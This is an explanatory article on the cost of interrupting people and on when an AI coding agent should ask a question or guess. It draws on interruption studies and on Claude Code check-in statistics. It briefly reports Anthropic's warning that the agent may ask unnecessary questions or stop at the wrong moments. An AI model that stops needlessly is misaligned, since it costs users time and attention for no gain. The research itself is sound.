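# What It Costs to Interrupt People, and When an AI Agent Should Ask Instead of Guess

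## Interruptions and agent check-ins

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026), a study of how several agents should share one person's attention, uses the example of a daily sales report. An employee has asked a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on a person's behalf, to build the report. Partway through, the agent needs to know which time zone defines a business day, but the instructions do not mention one and the employee has gone back to other work. If the agent counts days in UTC, the international reference time, and the company's shops are in California, every sale after four o'clock on a winter afternoon is counted in the next day's total. The report would still look plausible, and weeks might pass before anyone noticed the error.

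The agent can ask which time zone to use, or it can pick one and carry on. If it asks, the employee has to break off, read the question, answer it and find the way back into the other work. If it guesses, the employee may lose no time, but after a wrong guess somebody has to discover the mistake, correct the report and perhaps revisit decisions that relied on it. C is the loss from asking and L is the loss from a wrong guess, and both are easiest to compare in minutes of the person's time. Whether the agent should ask depends on how C compares with L multiplied by the chance that the guess is wrong.

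Many agents have other options too. They can check an older report or the company's existing code, which may show which time zone the company uses. They can also work on parts of the job that don't depend on the answer, such as the page layout, while they wait for a reply. Wang and colleagues model both options, and they let an agent withdraw a question if it finds the answer first. Their model never has an agent act on an assumption, which they list as a limitation because an agent that may guess has to choose between preventing errors and repairing them.

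### What counts as an interruption

An interruption occurs when someone suspends a task before finishing it and intends to return to it. Researchers call the suspended task the primary task, whether or not it is more important than the task that interrupts it. For example, someone who stops entering data to answer an email has interrupted the data entry. Psychologists usually study interruptions separately from doing two tasks at once, such as talking on the phone while driving.

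Definitions of interruption vary. *Interruption science as a research field* (Stangl and Riedl, 2023) describes an earlier review of 247 publications whose definitions shared five attributes: the person suspends a task, does not expect to, has an interrupting task to attend to, intends to resume, and breaks off because of something internal or external. That review kept only the suspension and the unexpectedness as necessary. For an agent's questions, the intention to resume matters more than the surprise. Users who have set an agent to work half expect a question, but they still have to find their place again afterwards unless they abandon the task it interrupted.

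Research on interruptions began in psychology in the 1920s, when Kurt Lewin's students Bluma Zeigarnik and Maria Ovsiankina reported that people tend to return to interrupted tasks and recall them more often than uninterrupted ones. Aviation accidents gave the research some of its practical urgency. Investigators found crew error to be a cause of 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001, and Dismukes, in *Concurrent Task Management and Prospective Memory*, counts five in which accidentally omitting a normal procedural step played a pivotal role. Researchers in medicine, driving and the military also study interruptions, but much of the literature that Trafton and Monk review in *Task Interruptions* comes from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers.

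### The timeline of an interruption

The standard timeline of an interruption comes from *Preparing to resume an interrupted task* (Trafton, Altmann and colleagues, 2003), which illustrates it with a phone that rings during a conversation with a colleague. The timeline also fits the sales report. Suppose the employee is writing a budget memo (the primary task) when a notification from the agent appears (the alert). The interruption lag is the time between the alert and the moment the employee turns to it, which the employee may use to finish a sentence. The interrupting task is reading the question, remembering what the report is for, deciding on a time zone and typing the answer. The resumption lag runs from sending the answer to the employee's first action back on the memo.

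These stretches of time do not all count in the same way. If the employee needs 40 seconds to read the question and reply, that time belongs in C, but a person with no other work to do would have spent it too. It also produces a useful answer, and the employee would have spent some of it anyway by putting the time zone in the original instructions. The resumption lag exists only because the employee broke off from other work, and it produces nothing useful. It is therefore the clearest loss from the interruption itself, even though it usually lasts only seconds in laboratory studies. The interruption can also cause less visible harm after work resumes, since people sometimes come back believing that they have completed a step and skip it.

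The interruption lag is harder to classify. An employee who finishes a sentence before looking at the alert loses very little, although the agent waits slightly longer. The lag can also save time later. Trafton and colleagues interrupted 17 employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory as they planned missions in a computer game about tanks. Eight participants saw a warning eight seconds before each interruption, and the other nine went straight to the interrupting task. The warned group prepared more, judging by what participants said aloud as they worked, and resumed the game faster, though the unwarned group got faster with practice.

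This experiment was small, and its software made resuming harder than usual. It moved the mouse cursor to a corner and deactivated every window in the game, so participants could not use either to mark their place. Office workers usually have more help. In video recordings that Trafton and Monk describe, people interrupted by a visitor looked back at the screen and used it to work out roughly what they had been doing.

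Why should there be a resumption lag at all, when the person was working on the memo a minute ago? Trafton and colleagues answer with a model of memory in which the most active goal at any moment governs what a person does. A goal's activation depends on how often the person has used it and on how old it is:

activation = ln(n / √T)

Here n is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal, and T is the time since the goal first formed. Suppose the employee, on seeing the alert, thinks of the memo's next paragraph ten times in four seconds. The goal's activation is then ln(10/2), or about 1.6. If the employee does not think of it again, its activation falls to ln(10/5), or about 0.7, by 25 seconds after the goal formed. The goal of answering the agent is newer and has decayed less, so it keeps directing behaviour until something in view, such as a half-written sentence, adds activation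 to the old goal. The authors consider this simplified equation reasonable for intervals of up to a few tens of seconds. Within that range, it suggests that a longer interruption makes it harder to return to the task, and that a warning or a visible reminder makes it easier.

### What agents stop to ask

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. An agent carries out the steps of a task itself, whereas a conversational chatbot mostly produces text for a person to use as they choose. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, have it debug programs, draft documents and analyse data. At many points in a long job of this kind, the agent may find that it lacks something it needs.

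A check-in is any stop at which an agent seeks a person's input. The question about the time zone is a clarifying question, because the instructions lack a fact or preference. Sometimes the agent asks the user to choose between two or three ways to proceed that it has already worked out. In a permission prompt, the agent asks the user to approve one specific action, such as running a command that deletes files. An agent may also present a whole plan for approval, or ask for something it cannot supply itself, such as a password.

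In February 2026 Anthropic published a breakdown of why Claude Code, its coding agent, stops on its own. The last column of the table is a rough judgement, not Anthropic's, of whether guessing was a real alternative to stopping.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Could it have guessed instead? |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between proposed approaches | 35% | Yes, by picking one |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Seldom |
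| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Yes, by assuming a meaning |
| To request missing credentials, tokens or access | 12% | No |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% | It could have acted, but without authority |

The listed reasons add up to 92%, and Anthropic notes that the list is not exhaustive. On this reading, 48% of the stops (35% plus 13%) are like the sales report example, where the agent could have made an assumption and continued. Estimating C and L won't help an agent that needs a password. Requests for approval are different again, because the agent has already chosen an action and needs only the user's consent.

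The percentages come from a large sample of 500,000 completed turns in interactive sessions, where a turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops. The classifications are less reliable. Claude, the model inside Claude Code, analysed each pause along with the surrounding session and grouped similar reasons, and Anthropic's staff then merged some groups and edited their names. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could, but privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying sessions. Some categories are also hard to separate. "Which time zone should I use?" looks like a request for clarification, while "UTC or Pacific time?" looks like a choice between approaches, though the employee has the same problem in both cases. The percentages are best read as rough proportions for one product that people use overwhelmingly for software.

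They also don't show how many of the stops were worthwhile. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that it can detect its own uncertainty to some extent. But Anthropic warns that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

The 11% for approval probably understates how often users had to approve something, because approval prompts can appear in the middle of a turn as well as at its end. By default, Claude Code used to ask before running commands or modifying files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that new sessions on several of the company's plans began to start in "auto mode" in August 2026. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks the dangerous ones, and manual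 approvals return only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Users had been approving 97% of the prompts, so most of the check-ins that disappeared were ones they routinely approved. The agent still asks users what they want, because a safety check cannot determine that.

### Watching, working elsewhere, away

The same question can be a small or a large burden, depending on what the user is doing when it arrives. Wang and colleagues divide the burden of asking into the disturbance from the notification, the time the person takes to answer, and the delay to the task while the question waits. The answering time may stay much the same all day, but the disturbance and the delay vary greatly.

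A user who is watching the agent has no other task to suspend and already has the details of the report in mind, so C is little more than the time it takes to answer. L tends to be smaller too, because someone who sees the agent choose UTC can correct it before it builds anything on that choice. But watching takes attention, and people supervise individual steps less as they gain experience. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so many of them were evidently still monitoring it.

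A user who is doing other work goes through the whole timeline, from alert to resumption lag. The employee with the budget memo is in this situation, which is the one most interruption research describes. Johnston and colleagues report that Codex lets people follow several agents in separate threads and step in when one needs clarification, review or correction. The other work may therefore be supervising another agent, and the user can lose their place in that too.

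A question doesn't interrupt any work at the computer if the user is away, asleep or in a meeting with notifications off, so the main drawback of asking is delay. In Wang and colleagues' model, a person who is available in any given period with probability a answers a lone question after 1/a periods on average. If an employee has a one-in-eight chance of checking in during any given hour, the agent waits about eight hours on average for a reply that takes seconds to type. Long waits also occur in practice. When Johnston and colleagues measured how long Codex worked each day, they excluded all gaps of more than 30 minutes because Codex was waiting for its user during most of them.

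An agent that sits idle for eight hours doesn't take eight hours of the employee's time, so the delay can't be counted in C as eight hours. The delay matters little if nobody needs the sales report until next week, but it matters a great deal if the report is due at 9 a.m. and the agent stopped at 1 a.m. According to Anthropic, engineers at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, leave research agents running overnight and expect finished code for review by morning. They would lose most of a night's work if one early question blocked everything else.

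One user can pass through all three situations during a single job. In Anthropic's data, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to wait through. One turn in a thousand ran longer than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September. Few people will watch a screen for that long. If the agent asks about the time zone in the first minute, the employee may still be there to answer, but half an hour later the same question interrupts their work on the memo.

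## Measuring the time an interruption takes

Published figures for the time an interruption takes range from under a second to nearly half an hour. The agent can ask almost anything if the employee loses only two seconds by leaving the budget memo to answer, but few questions are worth a 25-minute loss. The figures differ mainly because researchers started and stopped timing at different events, and some included time people spent on other useful work.

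At the short end, *Task Interruption* (Altmann and Trafton, 2004) timed students from the end of an interruption to their next click in the task they had left, which took 3.8 seconds on average. At the long end, *No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005) followed office workers and recorded how long they took to return to work they had broken off, which was 25 minutes and 26 seconds on average. *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2007) logged what people did on their computers after email and chat alerts. *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* (Parnin and Rugaber) measured how long programmers took to change any code after a break. *What makes interruptions disruptive?* (Gillie and Broadbent, 1989) reported experiments that timed whole stretches of a task before and after an interruption.

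| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resumption lag (Altmann and Trafton) | The interrupting task ends | The person makes a first action back in the primary task | 3.8 seconds on average |
| Time per item (Gillie and Broadbent) | The person goes back to the primary task | The person finishes it (total time divided by items collected) | 26.0 seconds after a complex interruption, 22.4 without one |
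| Diversion (Iqbal and Horvitz) | The person switches to the program that sent the alert | The person reopens any program they had left | 9 min 33 s for email, 8 min for chat |
| Resumption phase (Iqbal and Horvitz) | The diversion ends | The person stays more than 15 seconds in a program they had left | About 11 to 17 minutes on average |
| Edit lag (Parnin and Rugaber) | Activity in the code editor restarts after a break of 15 minutes or more | The programmer makes a first change to the code | Under 1 minute in 10% of sessions, over 30 minutes in about 30% |
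| Return time (Mark and colleagues) | The person leaves a piece of work | The person comes back to it on the same day | 25 min 26 s on average |

Two of these measures can give very different results for the same interruption. Suppose the employee leaves the memo at 10:00, answers the agent in 40 seconds, takes a phone call, reads some email and reopens the memo at 10:25. The employee then takes four seconds to find their place and type the first new word. The return time is 25 minutes, but answering the agent accounts for only 40 seconds of it.

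### Why it takes time to resume

The equation for a goal's activation, in which frequent use raises activation and age lowers it, is part of the memory-for-goals theory. Altmann and Trafton (2002) proposed the theory in *Memory for goals* as an alternative to the goal stack, an idea psychologists had borrowed from computing. In a stack, finishing the newest goal brings back the one before it. An employee whose memory worked this way would finish answering the agent and immediately recall the memo's next paragraph. Altmann and Trafton instead treat goals as ordinary memories, which fade and compete with each other.

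Old goals fade slowly after the person has finished with them, so they can still compete with the current goal. In the theory, the interference level is the expected activation of the strongest competitor. A goal with activation above that level usually directs what the person does, but activation fluctuates at random, so a goal only slightly above it will sometimes lose to a competitor.

A person therefore has to strengthen a new goal, by bringing it to mind repeatedly, before it can direct what they do. In the paper's simulation, they can do this about ten times a second. They can't keep it up for long, because a goal that becomes too strong keeps intruding after they have moved on to something else.

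When the employee opens the agent's question, the goal of answering it gets this treatment while the goal of writing the memo's next paragraph decays. In the earlier example, the employee had thought of the paragraph ten times, and 25 seconds after that goal formed, its activation had fallen to about 0.7. Suppose the goal of typing the answer is four seconds old by then and has also been retrieved ten times. Its activation is ln(10/2), or about 1.6, well above the paragraph's. If the employee had thought of the paragraph ten more times during the interruption, its activation would be ln(20/5), or about 1.4, and most of the gap would have closed.

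Rehearsal of this kind is hard to keep up while reading and answering a question, so the person usually needs a cue, either in view or in their thoughts, to recall the suspended goal. The cue only works if the person attended to it and the goal together before leaving. A half-written sentence meets this condition because the employee was looking at it while planning what to write next. A cue also works better if it points to few other goals. The memo's title has been on the screen through every paragraph, so it is a poor reminder of any particular one.

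The theory predicts that long interruptions slow people down and that warnings and visible reminders help them. It also implies that each extra second of interruption should matter less than the one before, because decay slows over time. A demanding interruption should be worse than an easy one of the same length because it leaves less room for rehearsal. Altmann and Trafton originally tested the theory on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between pegs and have to keep setting goals aside, so the predictions about interruptions still needed their own experiments.

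### Laboratory tests

In their test of cues, Altmann and Trafton had 96 undergraduates at Michigan State University play the tank game that Trafton and colleagues had used in their warning experiment. In four experiments of 24 students each, an alert appeared 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds before an interruption. Some students could still see the game during those seconds, while others saw a blank screen. All of them then spent 30 to 45 seconds classifying objects on a simulated radar display before the computer returned them to the game. The students were interrupted thirty times over three 20-minute blocks of play.

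Students took 3.8 seconds to make their first click back in the game, compared with an average of 1.9 seconds between clicks without an interruption. Each interruption therefore added about 1.9 seconds, or just under a minute over all thirty. Altmann and Trafton also designed the experiment to make the effect easy to see. Their software triggered each interruption with one of the student's own mouse clicks, when the student was likely to be in the middle of carrying something out, and it prevented the student from using the cursor position as a reminder.

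The result on cues was less clear. After an eight-second warning, students who could see the game resumed faster than those with a blank screen. The difference fell just short of statistical significance at six seconds, and there was none at two or four. The difference appeared because students with blank screens got slower with longer warnings, not because students who could see the game got faster. This doesn't fit Altmann and Trafton's suggestion that people need six to eight seconds to find a useful cue and commit it to memory, since longer warnings should then have helped students who could see the game. When they analysed the four experiments together, the advantage of seeing the game was only marginal, and they could not show that it depended on the length of the warning.

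For years, researchers often failed to confirm the prediction that longer interruptions make people slower to resume a task, partly because the interruptions they tested were too long. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found the effect using a planning puzzle called the Tower of London. The longer a goal had been suspended, the longer people took to retrieve it. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, then measured how resumption time changed across a range of interruption lengths. Their students programmed a simulated video recorder by clicking buttons to enter start times and channels. Every few seconds the recorder vanished and the student had to follow a moving aeroplane with the mouse.

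In their first experiment, 12 students resumed after 1.5 seconds on average, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks when nothing interrupted them. The added cost was 0.6 seconds. Interruptions of 3, 8 and 13 seconds produced steadily longer lags. A second experiment extended the range to 58 seconds, and the averages closely followed a logarithmic curve:

resumption lag in milliseconds = 1032 + 189.4 × ln(length of the interruption in seconds)

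This gives 1.24 seconds after a 3-second interruption and 1.80 seconds after a 58-second one. Making the interruption about nineteen times as long added only 0.56 seconds, and most of that increase came in the first 13 to 23 seconds of interruption. The authors draw no conclusions about interruptions longer than a minute.

Their third experiment varied the difficulty of the interruption. Thirty-six students, in three groups, faced either a blank screen, the aeroplane, or a memory task in which they heard a letter every 1.6 seconds and had to decide whether it came before or after the previous one in the alphabet. The average lags were 1.32, 1.61 and 1.79 seconds, respectively. Each extra second of the letter task added about 39 milliseconds to the lag, compared with 11 for the blank screen. This fits the idea that people rehearse their place when they can. The lag still grew a little with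 the blank screen, so rehearsal doesn't seem to fully stop the decay.

Interference from other memories could explain some of these results just as well as decay does. Monk and colleagues accept that interference causes much forgetting, but they point to an earlier experiment in which people resumed faster when interruptions came more often. If competing goals had been building up, people should have resumed more slowly. Either explanation is a reason for short, easy questions and a screen that keeps the user's place, so the dispute matters little to an agent's designer.

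Gillie and Broadbent had reached a different conclusion in 1989, that length alone does not make an interruption disruptive. Their participants played a text adventure game in which they memorised a shopping list of five or seven items and moved between shops to collect them. Each of the four experiments had ten participants and a different interruption. Simple arithmetic did not reliably slow people down, whether it lasted thirty seconds or two and three-quarter minutes. People did slow down after memorising and recalling a list of words for two and three-quarter minutes, and after about 50 seconds of arithmetic in which letters stood for digits. Gillie and Broadbent concluded that disruption depends on how closely the interruption resembles the main task and how much processing it requires.

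Gillie and Broadbent's results on difficulty agree with those of Monk and colleagues, and their results on length may not actually conflict. Both of the simple arithmetic interruptions lasted at least 30 seconds, and the curve is nearly flat by then. Gillie and Broadbent also measured the average time per item over the rest of the problem, which can hide a delay of a second or two at the start. Measures of overall speed have other problems too, and some studies that used them found that interrupted people worked faster.

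Each experiment had only ten people, so failing to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none. Participants took 2.3 seconds longer per item with the short arithmetic interruption than with no interruption, and 2.6 seconds longer with the long one. The word lists, which did produce a reliable effect, added 3.4 seconds. The evidence that similarity matters is also weak. The word-list task resembled the game because both relied on memory, but it also started at once and gave people no chance to rehearse. Participants also seem to have been slower on the word-list problems even before the interruption arrived, which the authors found puzzling.

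The resumption lags in these experiments are all far shorter than the minutes that field studies report. If the curve from Monk and colleagues held for an hour-long interruption, sixty times the longest they tested, it would predict a resumption lag of 2.6 seconds. People at work must therefore be doing something besides retrieving a goal in those minutes.

### Timing people at work

Mark and colleagues spent more than 700 hours watching 24 people (seven managers, nine analysts and eight software developers) at an American company that provided technology and accounting services to financial firms. An observer followed each person for three days, timing events to the second, and then grouped the events into "working spheres", which are sets of activities with a common purpose, such as preparing a proposal or fixing a client's problem. People worked in 11.7 different spheres on average and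 spent about 11 minutes in one before switching or breaking off. Interruptions ended 57% of these stretches of work.

The return time of 25 minutes and 26 seconds covers only the 77% of interrupted work that people resumed on the same day. Before returning, they worked in an average of 2.26 other spheres. At the average of 11 minutes each, those would take about 25 minutes. This estimate is rough, partly because the 11-minute average excludes personal activities and general administration, but it suggests that other activities account for most of the return time. Some of the gaps weren't work. People had interrupted themselves in 52% of cases, often for personal reasons, which include lunch.

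The times also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 54 minutes and 48 seconds, more than twice the average. Since no return can take less than zero time, a spread that wide means that a minority of very long absences pulled the average up, and a typical return was probably much quicker. Nine times out of ten, people went back on their own initiative, which took about 21 minutes on average. When a phone call or a colleague prompted the return, it took more than an hour.

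Participants in Mark and colleagues' study said interruptions made them forget what they had been doing, and one sometimes repeated a test after losing track of it. They objected mainly to interruptions that pulled them into a different working sphere. One manager called those "disruptions" and regarded questions about the current work as helpful "interactions". An agent's question could be either. A time-zone question is less disruptive for an employee who is already checking sales figures than for one writing the budget memo.

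Logging software can record exactly what happens on a screen, which observers can't do. Iqbal and Horvitz ran it for two weeks on the main computers of 27 people at Microsoft, including developers, researchers and managers, and recorded 2,267 hours of activity. They counted an alert as the cause if someone switched to the email or chat program within 15 seconds of it. People responded that quickly to 41% of email alerts and 71% of chat alerts.

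People then stayed away from their earlier programs for an average of 9 minutes and 33 seconds after an email alert and 8 minutes after a chat alert. They spent much of this time on other messages and programs. In the resumption phase that followed, they cycled through the windows they had left before settling in one of them for more than 15 seconds. This phase averaged about 16 minutes for email and 11 to 12 for chat. The two email averages add up to around 26 minutes, close to the return time that Mark and colleagues found with an observer and a notebook.

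The resumption phase may be long because people struggle to pick up their work or because they have started on something else, and a log of windows doesn't show which. Iqbal and Horvitz suspect that people were recalling the task and refocusing on it, and some participants said in interviews that they had trouble restoring the context. After 27% of alerts, people were two hours into the resumption phase and had still not resumed the window they were last using. Including all of those cases would make the average at least 32 minutes (27% of 120), so the reported averages of 11 to 17 minutes must leave out the longest absences or describe a different set of returns.

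The logs are also some evidence for the memory for goals theory outside the laboratory. People went back sooner to windows that were at least three-quarters visible than to windows that other programs had mostly covered. The visible window may have acted as a cue, but people may also leave work in view when they plan to return to it soon. They also completed paragraphs at a much higher rate than usual before turning to an alert, perhaps to make the work easier to resume.

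Parnin and Rugaber studied programming, where they expected recovery to take minutes because a program involves so much detail. They analysed recordings of 85 programmers, most of them volunteers using the Eclipse code editor. They counted a new session whenever activity resumed after a gap of at least 15 minutes. Of nearly 10,000 sessions, about 5,200 lasted at least a minute and contained an edit. Programmers made their first edit within a minute in only 10% of these, and took more than half an hour to make it in about 30%.

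More detailed data from 12 of the programmers, all at one company, showed that they usually looked around the code before editing, visiting seven places on average. In 17% of sessions, they made their first edit in the same section of code as their last edit before the break, and in 35% of those sessions they made it within a minute of resuming work. The old location may have reminded them what to do next. They may also have been more likely to continue in the same place when the remaining work was simple.

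Edit lag runs until a programmer starts typing, but programmers do plenty of work without typing. Parnin and Rugaber think many of the longest lags were debugging sessions. The recordings also don't show whether the programmer was resuming an old task or thinking about a new one, or whether the gap was an interruption, a meeting or a night's sleep. Parnin and Rugaber therefore call their values an upper bound on the time it takes to resume. The measure is less accurate now that programmers can hand the typing to an agent, because they can be fully back at work without editing a line.

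### Where "23 minutes and 15 seconds" comes from

The most widely repeated figure on interruptions is that people need 23 minutes and 15 seconds to regain their focus. Articles often credit it to the 2005 study by Mark and colleagues, but that paper gives 25 minutes and 26 seconds. The 23-minute figure comes from a Gallup interview with Gloria Mark, the study's lead author. Asked how long it takes to get back to work after an interruption, Mark said that people had resumed 81.9% of interrupted work on the same day, after 23 minutes and 15 seconds on average, "which I guess is not so long".

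In the interview, Mark also spoke of 36 people instead of the paper's 24, and of 12.2 working spheres instead of 11.7. She was probably describing a larger sample from the same line of research. In both cases, researchers shadowed people at work and timed how long they took to return to something they had left.

| | 2005 paper | Gallup interview |
|---|---|---|
| People observed | 24 | 36 |
| Interrupted work resumed the same day | 77.2% | 81.9% |
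| Average return time | 25 min 26 s | 23 min 15 s |
| Standard deviation | 54 min 48 s | Not given |
| Other activities before returning | 2.26 working spheres | About two tasks |

Both averages run from when the person leaves the work until they return to it. They include the interruption and everything that follows it before the return, so neither is a resumption lag. They don't measure concentration either, because an observer can note that an analyst has reopened a spreadsheet at 10:25 but not whether the analyst is concentrating on it. Someone who returns after two minutes could stay distracted for longer than someone who returns after an hour. Mark said in the interview that reorienting takes effort, especially when papers or windows have moved in the meantime. When the interviewer suggested that interruptions must reduce productivity, Mark agreed but said that the size of the loss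 was unknown.

The popular version of the 23-minute figure is especially misleading for agents. Mark excluded interruptions of two minutes or less from one part of the analysis, reasoning that people should be able to reorient themselves after a break that short. Most employees could answer the time-zone question well within two minutes. Attributing 23 minutes to that question would include the time the employee spent on a phone call, email and lunch.

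### People supervising agents

All of these studies assume that a person is either doing the primary task or away from it. That may not be true of someone with an agent running in the background. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) looked at the short waits while an agent works, and its participants described dividing their attention instead of switching it. They kept an eye on the agent while trying to do something else, because it might finish, stall or ask for something at any moment. Each participant had a single task in the study, but four said they ran several agents at once in their own work, and one described "skipping between conversations".

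If the employee glances at the agent every minute while writing the memo, they lose some time before the agent asks anything. Each glance is a short interruption, and the laboratory curve suggests that people recover quickly from a glance of a few seconds. But there may be many glances, and a measurement that starts with the agent's question leaves them out. A better measurement would compare how much of the memo the employee writes in half an hour with and without an agent running. It might also show a benefit from questions, if people who trust the agent to alert them stop checking on it.

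Screen recordings alone can't show reliably what a person is paying attention to. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) recorded ten US developers in March 2026 as they used GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. It warns that neither window focus nor scrolling proves attention. A developer may leave the agent's pane open while looking elsewhere, which would inflate the time apparently spent monitoring it, or may read code without touching the mouse. Iqbal and Horvitz's logs have the same weakness, and it is worse when the work is mostly reading what an agent has done. *Beyond the Prompt* suggests using eye tracking to see where people look.

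### Which clock suits which check-in

A permission prompt that takes a few seconds to read and approve is the closest match to the laboratory interruptions. The right measure for it is the resumption lag minus the pause the person would have made between two actions anyway. That difference was 0.6 seconds with the video recorder and 1.9 seconds with the tank game. A budget memo probably requires the employee to hold more in mind than either task, so the figure for office work may well be higher, but the experiments provide no evidence that it would reach minutes.

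The time-zone question should be timed the same way if the employee knows the answer. If the employee has to open last year's report or ask a colleague, it is better to measure the time from when they leave the memo to when they return to it, minus any unrelated work. A question sent by email can also take up more time, because it brings the employee to an inbox full of other messages, which can easily lead to a diversion like those in Iqbal and Horvitz's logs. Not all of that time should count against the agent, since the people Iqbal and Horvitz interviewed said they habitually checked their email whether or not an alert had arrived.

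Choosing between two designs or approving a long plan takes more thought and leaves less opportunity to rehearse the suspended work. Someone who returns to their own code after spending twenty minutes on an agent's plan is much like Parnin and Rugaber's programmers after a break. If they still edit the code themselves, edit lag is an upper limit on the time they need to find their place.

Only the time spent answering needs measuring if the user is watching the agent. If the user is away, it is more useful to measure the whole time from the agent's question to the reply. Even people at their desks can take a while to respond. Participants in Iqbal and Horvitz's study turned to their email an average of five minutes after an alert.

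Return time is useful for scheduling. If the memo is due at noon and the agent interrupts at 11:30, it matters that people often do two other things before going back to what they left. Return time already includes the time the employee spends typing the answer, "Pacific", so the two should never be added together.

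## Measuring the errors an interruption causes

All of these measures stop counting once the person is working again, even if they have resumed in the wrong place. Suppose the budget memo needs figures for twelve departments, and the employee has just copied the seventh from a spreadsheet when the agent asks about the time zone. Three seconds after answering, the employee is typing figures again. Judged by this short resumption lag, the question did almost no harm, but the employee may have skipped the eighth department or entered the seventh twice.

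A slip like this belongs in C because the agent's question made it more likely. It takes no extra time when it happens, but somebody who later notices that the memo's total is wrong has to spend time finding out why.

### Losing one's place in a procedure

People rarely make slips in routine tasks, so researchers have struggled to collect enough to study. Botvinick and Bylsma interrupted people making coffee, and had them make 50 cups to get enough errors to analyse. For *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) designed a computer task that produces slips much faster.

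The task has seven steps, whose first letters spell UNRAVEL. At each step the screen shows a letter and a digit that vary in colour, style and position, and the student answers one question about them by pressing a key. At U the student decides whether a character is underlined or italic, at N whether the letter is near to or far from the start of the alphabet, and at R whether a character is red or yellow. After L the student starts again at U. Any display could be used with any of the seven questions, so the screen doesn't show which step comes next. The students could all spell the word and had a sheet with the rules beside the computer, so they only had to remember their place in the word.

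Each step has its own pair of keys, so the researchers could tell from a keypress which step the student had in mind. A sequence error is a response to the wrong step, such as answering R's question straight after U's. The researchers separately counted wrong answers to the right step.

About every six steps, the display disappeared and the student had to type a few characters and press Return, which immediately brought up the next display. Each student had 40 of these interruptions in a session of about half an hour. Two hundred students typed four characters each time, and another hundred typed two.

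| | Four characters | Two characters |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the interruption | 4.4 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| Sequence errors on the first step afterwards | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| Sequence errors on the next four steps | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Extra time on the first step afterwards | 0.3 seconds | No reliable difference |

The longer interruption tripled the rate of sequence errors, and the shorter one, typing two characters, doubled it. The shorter one took about as long as an ordinary step of the task, and students resumed at their normal speed afterward, so a researcher who measured only time would have missed the increase in errors.

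Students who went back to the right step answered its question as accurately as usual, so the interruptions had only made them lose their place, not made them careless in general. After the four-character interruptions, students were more likely to repeat the step they had just done than to skip the next one, whereas in uninterrupted work they were more likely to skip a step.

Altmann and colleagues extend the memory-for-goals theory to explain why the students made more mistakes without slowing down much. While someone attends to one step, activation spreads to the next and makes it easier to recall. An interruption stops this spread, and the correct step then has to compete with others the student has used recently. The speed of recall depends on whichever step is most active, right or wrong, while its accuracy depends on how far the correct step stands out from the rest. When many steps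 are active, a wrong one can therefore come to mind as quickly as the right one. The researchers had not yet built a working model of this explanation, which they suggest as future work.

The percentages probably overstate the risk for someone working carefully, because students who scored above 90% in any quarter of the session had to go faster in the next one. Sequence error rates also varied between students, from zero to 18% in the four-character experiment. But the scoring is lenient in that it compares each step only with the one before. A student who skipped N and carried on from R made one error, and the steps after it were scored as correct. An employee who skips the eighth department and copies the other four perfectly still has a memo with a department missing.

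### Nurses giving medication

Nurses often carry out ordered procedures while others interrupt them, and their mistakes can injure patients. In *Association of Interruptions With an Increased Risk and Severity of Medication Administration Errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2010) observed 98 nurses on six wards across two Sydney teaching hospitals as they prepared and gave 4,271 medications to 720 patients. Observers noted each interruption and each procedural failure, such as not checking a patient's identity. The researchers compared these notes with the patients' charts to find clinical errors, such as a wrong dose.

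| | No interruptions | Three interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Medications given | 2,005 | About 175 |
| At least one procedural failure | 69.6% | 84.6% |
| At least one clinical error | 25.3% | 38.9% |

In the study's statistical model, each interruption was associated with a relative increase of 12.1% in procedural failures and 12.7% in clinical errors. Clinical errors occurred in 25.3% of uninterrupted medications, so one interruption would bring the rate to about 28.5%. The errors also became more serious, with the estimated risk of a major error rising from 2.3% without interruptions to 4.7% with four. More experienced nurses did not make fewer clinical errors, and they had more procedural failures.

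The raw totals show no increase in clinical errors from interruptions in general. Clinical errors occurred in 25.0% of all the medications, slightly below the rate for those given without interruption. By subtraction, the rate for all interrupted medications was 24.7%. The large difference in the table comes from a small group of medications with three interruptions. Procedural failures were more common with interruptions, occurring in 79% of interrupted medications and 70% of the others.

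The study also can't establish that interruptions caused the errors, because nobody assigned the interruptions at random. A complicated medication takes longer to prepare and involves more steps, so there is more time for someone to interrupt and more to get wrong. A busy shift can produce both interruptions and mistakes. Some interruptions may have followed a mistake, if a colleague spotted a problem and spoke up. The link with clinical errors held regardless of the hospital and the nurse's characteristics, but the same nurse on the same ward still has both easy and difficult medications to give. In the UNRAVEL experiment, by contrast, software decided when to interrupt, so the extra errors must be due to the interruptions, but the task is nothing like nursing on a hospital ward.

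### Worse work without a countable error

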